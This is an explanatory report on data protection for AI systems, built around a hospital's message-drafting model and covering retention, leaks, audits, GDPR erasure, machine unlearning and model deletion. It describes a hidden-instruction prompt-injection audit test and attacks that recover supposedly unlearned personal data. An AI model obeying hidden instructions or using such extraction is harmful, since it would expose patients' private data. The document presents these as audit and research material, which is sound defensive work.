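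Google gives users the least control over chats that its reviewers have read, since deleting a chat doesn't remove the reviewers' copy. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but this doesn't help much if the text itself identifies someone. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its systems flag them as violations. It keeps feedback and associated data for five years, while Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years.

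OpenAI says its staff or contractors may read chats for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It logs this access. It also advises people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review, which is sensible but hard to follow for someone who wants advice about an illness.

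By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces or from its API, which developers use to build products. A receptionist who pastes a message into her personal account instead of the hospital's workspace loses that protection, even if the model is the same.

### Zero retention and safety monitoring

The strictest option is "zero data retention", where the supplier keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. This conflicts with monitoring for misuse, because some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests.

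Anthropic at first put monitoring ahead of zero retention. It announced in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that from 9 June 2026 it would keep prompts and outputs from its strongest models for 30 days, even for organisations that had zero retention. Only approved reviewers could read them, and a log they couldn't alter would record each access. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that businesses objected and that Microsoft and others restricted internal use of the models.

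OpenAI and Anthropic then developed similar systems. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for misuse across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI receives only a signal about the kind of risk and how serious it is. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) followed on 1 September with a system that keeps monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system entered public beta in November.

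Zero data retention still has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. It also warns developers that some features may store data even with zero retention on, and reserves the right to make models ineligible for it. Willing advises buyers to ask whether the promise of zero retention covers logs, metadata and safety signals, who holds the encryption keys, and which countries' authorities could access the servers.

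These arrangements also give the customer more work. If the monitoring data is stored in the hospital's own cloud account, the hospital has to secure it, and a wrong setting could expose tens of thousands of prompts.

### Three leaks from 2026

The news site Cybernews found that anyone could reach an online storage area belonging to 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to AI models from several companies. This failure of the most basic access control exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, gives a slightly higher file count. Nobody has confirmed that criminals copied the files, but nobody could rule it out without complete access logs.

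In other cases, companies had added the code that leaked data to their own websites. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 chatbot sites, including some for health and legal advice, using a browser modified to trace each piece of outgoing data to the user action that triggered it. Half of the sites sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Many also sent email addresses, which would let a tracker link a conversation to a person. The sites needed to limit what outside scripts could read on pages where people type private things, because encryption and careful staff wouldn't have prevented these leaks.

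The security company Dragos found leaks further along the supply chain. From July to November, its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and fake login details that would alert the researchers if anyone used them. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that third parties opened the links and tried the logins. An opened link is weak evidence of a leak because software may open links automatically to scan them, but a login attempt is harder to explain innocently. Dragos attributes the leaks to several failures, including break-ins at providers and unauthorized reading of prompts by companies that resell access to models.

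### Checks an auditor can run

The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, publishes a toolkit for AI audits. It lists evidence such as security policies, employment contracts that require staff to follow them, and minutes of meetings about privacy. The ICO also looks for proof that each party in a supply chain has checked whether people know where their data will go. Such documents show that an organisation has rules, but an auditor also has to test whether the controls work. At the hospital, the auditor could use invented patients and do the following:

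1. Sign in as a receptionist and ask for a draft that needs a test result. The result should be missing from the prompt as well as the draft.
2. Compare the list of staff who left or changed jobs in the past three months with the accounts that still work, including those of agents.
3. Pick 300 log entries at random and look for a reason for each access. If all 300 have one, up to 1% of all entries could still be unjustified, at 95% confidence.
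4. Send a message with a harmless hidden instruction, such as a request to include a certain word in the reply. Even if the system obeys, it should be unable to open anyone else's record.
5. Put a unique link in an invented patient's message, as Dragos did, and wait several months to see whether anyone opens it.
6. Try to open the hospital's storage from outside without signing in, and record what the staff's web page sends to other companies.
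7. Compare the retention period in the supplier's contract with the account settings and with the oldest prompt still in storage.

The hospital should repeat the first and fourth checks whenever it changes the model, the search software or the agent's permissions.

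## Correcting, deleting and retiring data and models

Patients can ask the hospital to correct or delete their data at any time, including after engineers have trained a model on it. Staff can find and delete a patient's messages in a database within minutes, but a trained model has no patient entries to look up, so the hospital has to choose between several imperfect remedies.

### Rights over data and over models

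Four of the GDPR's rights matter most here:

- Access: people can get a copy of their data and learn where it came from and who received it.
- Correction: they can make the controller fix wrong data.
- Objection: they can make the controller stop, if it relies on legitimate interest or a public task and has no compelling reason to continue.
- Erasure: they can make the controller delete data, if one of six grounds applies.

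The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists the six grounds for erasure: the controller no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn consent, an objection has succeeded, the processing was unlawful, a law requires erasure, or an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent. A controller can still refuse for reasons of free expression, a legal duty or public task, public health, research and archives, or legal claims.

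CNIL, France's data-protection authority, states in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that people have these rights over training data and, unless the model is anonymous, over the model itself. Rights over the model are hard to put into practice because each message's contribution is spread through the model's parameters, and methods for tracing it are still a research topic.

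Even training data can be hard to search. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a person who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for all the personal data it had used to train its models. OpenAI replied that its training data has no index of people. It could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but found no match for this person's. Such a search could miss web pages that mention the person only by name. OpenAI also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. The person had called an earlier reply unsatisfactory but didn't answer the authority's last letter, so the authority treated the complaint as resolved, almost two years after the original request.

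CNIL suggests that developers ask people for prompts they think reveal their data. This could work for a public figure, but a patient who has never used the hospital's drafting tool can hardly supply one.

### One patient's request

Suppose a patient who sent the clinics four messages asks the hospital to erase everything it has about her. Engineers have already trained the model on her messages. The hospital has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex and the hospital tells her about the delay.

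| Place | What staff do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Message archive | Check how long the law requires the hospital to keep medical records | Messages stay until that period ends, for care only |
| Training copy | Find her messages through the code key | Deleted, with their labels |
| Backups | Add her request to a list of erasures | Her coded messages disappear when new backups overwrite the old ones |
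| Search store | Remove any archived messages that the drafting tool doesn't need for her care | Drafts can no longer draw on them |
| Prompts, drafts and logs | Delete drafts that aren't part of her medical record; keep the logs that the law requires | Partly deleted |
| Model | Choose one of the options below | Depends on the choice |

Her messages don't count as deleted if the hospital removes only her line in the code key and calls them anonymous while the text still points to her. In the EDPB's review of 764 controllers, several of the 32 participating authorities found organisations that did something similar, by masking part of the data or replacing identifiers.

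Erasing data from backups is difficult because changing a backup can damage it. Half of the authorities raised concerns about how organisations handle erasure in backups. If the hospital restores a two-month-old backup after a cyberattack, her coded messages come back, so staff have to use the list of past erasures to delete them again. The list needs only her patient number and the date, not the text of her messages.

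The code key also finds only messages she wrote. If her husband described her illness in one of his, staff would have to search for it separately, and she may need to tell them it exists.

### Five options for the model

The costs in the next table are invented. Suppose retraining the model costs €500 in computing and €8,000 in staff time for tests, and takes two weeks in all. Suppose also that forty patients a year ask the hospital to remove their data.

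| Option | Cost | Speed | Assurance that her data is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model and explain why | A few hours of work | Days | None |
| Block outputs | Software and regular checks | Days | None, though the data is harder to reach |
| Approximate unlearning | Little computing, but extensive tests | Days to weeks | Uncertain |
| Retrain every three months | €34,000 a year | Up to three and a half months | High |
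| Retrain after every request | €340,000 a year | Two weeks, if the hospital can keep up | High |

"High" applies only to the hospital's own training data. Retraining can't remove anything that the supplier's original model already knew about her.

Retraining after every request isn't practical, since forty two-week runs would take 80 weeks if the hospital did them one at a time. Retraining every three months is too slow, because a patient who asked just after a run began would wait longer than the legal maximum. A run every ten weeks would keep the longest wait to twelve weeks and cost about €44,000 a year. CNIL accepts periodic retraining, with output filters as a stopgap.

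Whether the hospital can refuse altogether depends on how sensitive the data is, what harm a leak would do and what removal would cost. According to CNIL, the developer of a large language model can in principle reject a public figure's request if retraining would be very expensive. But if a model for insurers reveals the settlement of someone's claim, CNIL says the company in principle has to offer a solution. The hospital is closer to the insurers' case, because health data is sensitive and €8,500 is hard to call disproportionate. It has a better argument for leaving the ranking tool unchanged until the next scheduled run, since that tool outputs only three urgency levels.

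To block personal data in outputs, CNIL prefers general rules that detect it over a list of people who have objected. A tool that refuses to discuss only certain people may reveal who is on the list. The drafting tool can't follow a general ban on personal data, because replies have to contain the patient's own details. Software could instead compare each name and number in a draft with the message and the record the tool has just looked up, and block any that appear in neither. This check would miss a story about a patient's illness that contained no name.

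### Exact unlearning

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen data from a model without fully retraining it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets a strict standard for it. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. The standard requires each possible model to be exactly as likely after unlearning as it would have been if the developer had never used the deleted data. Differential privacy doesn't meet this standard because it makes each record's influence small but not zero.

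Their method meets the standard by limiting in advance how far any record's influence can spread:

1. Engineers divide the data into separate parts, called shards, and train one model on each.
2. Within a shard, they add the data in slices and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. In use, the models vote on the answer.
4. When someone asks for deletion, engineers retrain only the model for that person's shard, starting from the last copy saved before her slice.

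If the hospital divides its 180,000 training messages into 20 shards of 9,000 and keeps each patient's messages together, one patient's request requires retraining on at most 9,000 messages, or 5% of the total. Dividing each shard into ten slices would make that retraining up to 5.5 times faster again if the patient's messages were in the last slice, but would save no time if they were in the first.

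The saving shrinks when requests arrive together, because they fall in different shards. With S shards and K patients, the average share of the training that engineers have to repeat is about

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K.

| Patients in one batch | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of full training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8 | 40% |
| 20 | 13 | 64% |
| 60 | 19 | 95% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once the requests exceed about three times the number of shards. In their experiments, which used 20 shards and 50 slices, unlearning was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image set, unlearning was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a model that had already learned from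 other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points.

The hospital also starts from an existing model, which helps. But each shard would contain only about 180 urgent messages, about 11 of them from patients who write in a second language. It is easy to combine twenty models' urgency ratings by vote, but much harder to combine twenty draft replies. The method would also save the hospital less than €500 of the €8,500, because staff would still have to test the new combination. It makes more sense for a developer whose main cost is computing, but the developer must choose it before training.

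### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods start from the finished model. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort them into three groups in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. One group changes the prompt, for example by adding instructions or garbling questions about the deleted data. Another changes how software picks words from the model's predictions. Neither of these changes the model's parameters, so the information remains in them.

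The third kind trains the model further. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training for the data to be forgotten, so the right next word becomes less likely. To keep the model useful, engineers usually add a second goal and increase

average error on the data to forget + λ × how well the model keeps its old behaviour on other data,

where λ sets the weight of the second goal. Another method trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the deleted data.

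Unlearning can reveal deleted data by making the right answer unusually unlikely. Suppose the next digit of a deleted phone number is 7. After unlearning, the model might give 7 a probability of almost zero and every other digit about 11%. It would never output the right number, but anyone who could see the probabilities could recover it by picking the least likely digit each time.

### Tests of whether the information is gone

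Hu and colleagues tried this attack. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, until both models could repeat every detail. They then used five unlearning methods to try to remove some of the details.

After one version of gradient ascent, a model answered questions about the deleted postcodes with nonsense. Researchers still recovered nearly 97% of the characters in the postcodes by picking the least likely letter or digit at each step, though the test covered only five people's postcodes, so the exact figure should be treated with caution. The method that trains refusals did no better. It seemed to have removed 82% of the information about birth years, on a scale that measures errors, but this fell to 3% when the researchers allowed the model to output only possible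 years. A fifth method resisted the simple attacks better, but a wider search still came closer to the right postcodes than random guessing did.

The researchers also trained a model without the deleted details, and the same attack did no better than chance against it. Comparing an unlearned model with one trained this way is the most informative test of unlearning, but a hospital that has trained the second model may as well use it in place of the first.

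The attack requires access to the model's probabilities, which clinic staff wouldn't have, but in other cases ordinary conversation can be enough to recover information. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, found that information that seemed gone when they asked single questions often came back when they asked the model to correct itself or continued the conversation. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports tests with hostile prompts and several languages, and likewise concludes that good results on plain questions don't show that a model will resist a determined attempt to recover the information.

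Stronger unlearning tends to damage the model. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (November 2026) compared methods for a model that handles images and text. The method most resistant to recovery still failed in about 9% of attacks, and the model's average score for general ability dropped to 35 out of 100.

These experiments may exaggerate the risk to a patient with four messages, because Hu's team made sure the models had memorised everything. They still give the hospital good reason not to tell her that approximate unlearning has erased her data.

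### False statements about real people

A chatbot can also produce false claims about someone without having memorised any record of them. In April 2024 noyb complained that ChatGPT had given a wrong birth date for a public figure, later identified as Max Schrems. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had told him it couldn't prevent the error. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending in late 2025.

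A second complaint, from March 2025, concerns a far more harmful falsehood. ChatGPT generated text stating that a Norwegian user named Holmen had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. Norway's authority received the complaint, the Irish authority took the lead that June, and noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026. Neither complaint has yet settled what a company must do when its model generates false information about a person.

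noyb argues that the GDPR's accuracy principle forbids such output. According to Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*, OpenAI had earlier told the group that it could block data on certain prompts but couldn't correct it. noyb's lawyer replied that companies can't just hide false information from users while still processing it internally.

That argument works best if the model learned the false claim from somewhere. If the model instead combined true facts about a man with a common type of crime story, there may be no false record to correct, and preventing the output may be the only correction possible. But blocking is a poor remedy if a reworded question gets around it, and blocking a man's name also suppresses true statements about him and anyone who shares the name. noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to fine-tune the model until the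 false results stop. Given how approximate unlearning has performed in tests, fine-tuning could also hide the false results without removing their source.

The hospital should first find the source of the error. If a draft wrongly says that a patient has diabetes, the mistake may be in her record, which staff can correct. If the record is right, the error came from the model. Staff should then delete the draft, send a correction if the reply has already gone out, and add the case to the system's tests.

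### Orders to delete models

US regulators have ordered companies to delete models more than once. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, told Cambridge Analytica to destroy the Facebook data it had obtained by deception and "any algorithms or equations" derived from it, Digiday reports. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum had to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts and, according to the FTC, the models it had built from users' photos. It had 90 days to comply and confirmed the deletion in January 2022, Mintz (2024) notes.

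A later settlement, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), required the owners of a weight-loss app for children to pay $1.5 million and delete the children's data and any models built on it. At the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, a face-recognition system had led staff to accuse innocent customers of theft. In 2023 the FTC required the company to delete the images and the algorithms based on them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

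The FTC now seems less willing to use this remedy. Its March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, didn't require any deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote a commissioner who said that people see such orders as "the more extreme measures". Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai, which the FTC hadn't accused of wrongdoing, deleted the photos and said it had also deleted the models trained on them. The FTC still orders companies to delete data, though. Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) reports one such order from June, after a breach that exposed information about 10.1 million students.

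The commissioner also said, reasonably, that a remedy has to solve the problem, but deletion did address it in this case. Reuters notes that the FTC had no power to fine OkCupid for the alleged violations. Without deletion, the settlement mainly required OkCupid to be truthful about its privacy practices in future, while Clarifai could have kept what it had gained from the photos.

An EU authority could more easily justify ordering the deletion of a fine-tuned model like the hospital's than of a large general-purpose model, because the fine-tuned model would be easier to replace. The hospital's managers therefore can't assume that the cost of retraining would prevent such an order.

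### Retiring the system

When the hospital replaces the system, it has to delete personal data it no longer needs and keep enough evidence to show what the old system did.

| Item | At retirement |
|---|---|
| Technical documents, test results, impact assessments | Keep; for a high-risk system, the AI Act sets ten years for the technical documents |
| Erasure requests and reasons for refusals | Keep for as long as the hospital may have to justify its decisions |
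| Logs | Keep for the required period, then delete |
| Messages and replies in medical records | Keep under the rules for those records |
| Training copy, test set and search store | Destroy |
| Model, including saved earlier versions | Destroy, unless a legal claim requires a copy |
| Code key | Destroy last, because staff need it to answer requests while coded copies exist |

Earlier versions of a model are easy to forget. An engineer may have saved a dozen copies during training, and some may contain data that patients later asked the hospital to remove.

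A legal claim can justify keeping a copy of a retired model. If a family says the system ranked a patient's message too low, experts may need to run the same version again. The hospital could keep one encrypted copy offline, with a named person in charge and a date for reviewing whether it's still necessary. Keeping every model in case someone sues would defeat the purpose of the storage limits.

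The EDPB advises controllers to confirm erasure and be able to prove it. The hospital's record should list each copy, where it was, who deleted it and when. It should also include the model's checksum, so that staff can recognise the file if a copy turns up later. For the cloud company's copies, including backups, the hospital needs written confirmation of deletion.

Finally, the hospital has to tell anyone who received the data or built on the model. The GDPR requires controllers to tell recipients of the data about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. CNIL recommends tracking downloads, requiring users by contract to switch to the current version, and encouraging them to delete old ones.

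Suppose the hospital had shared the model with two other clinic groups, and one of them had fine-tuned it. In its notice, the hospital should tell both groups which version it withdrew and why, whether a replacement exists, and by what date each group should confirm deletion. The group that fine-tuned the model also has to deal with its own version, which may still contain patients' data from the original. If the hospital had put the model online for anyone to download, it could publish the same notice but couldn't make people delete their copies.
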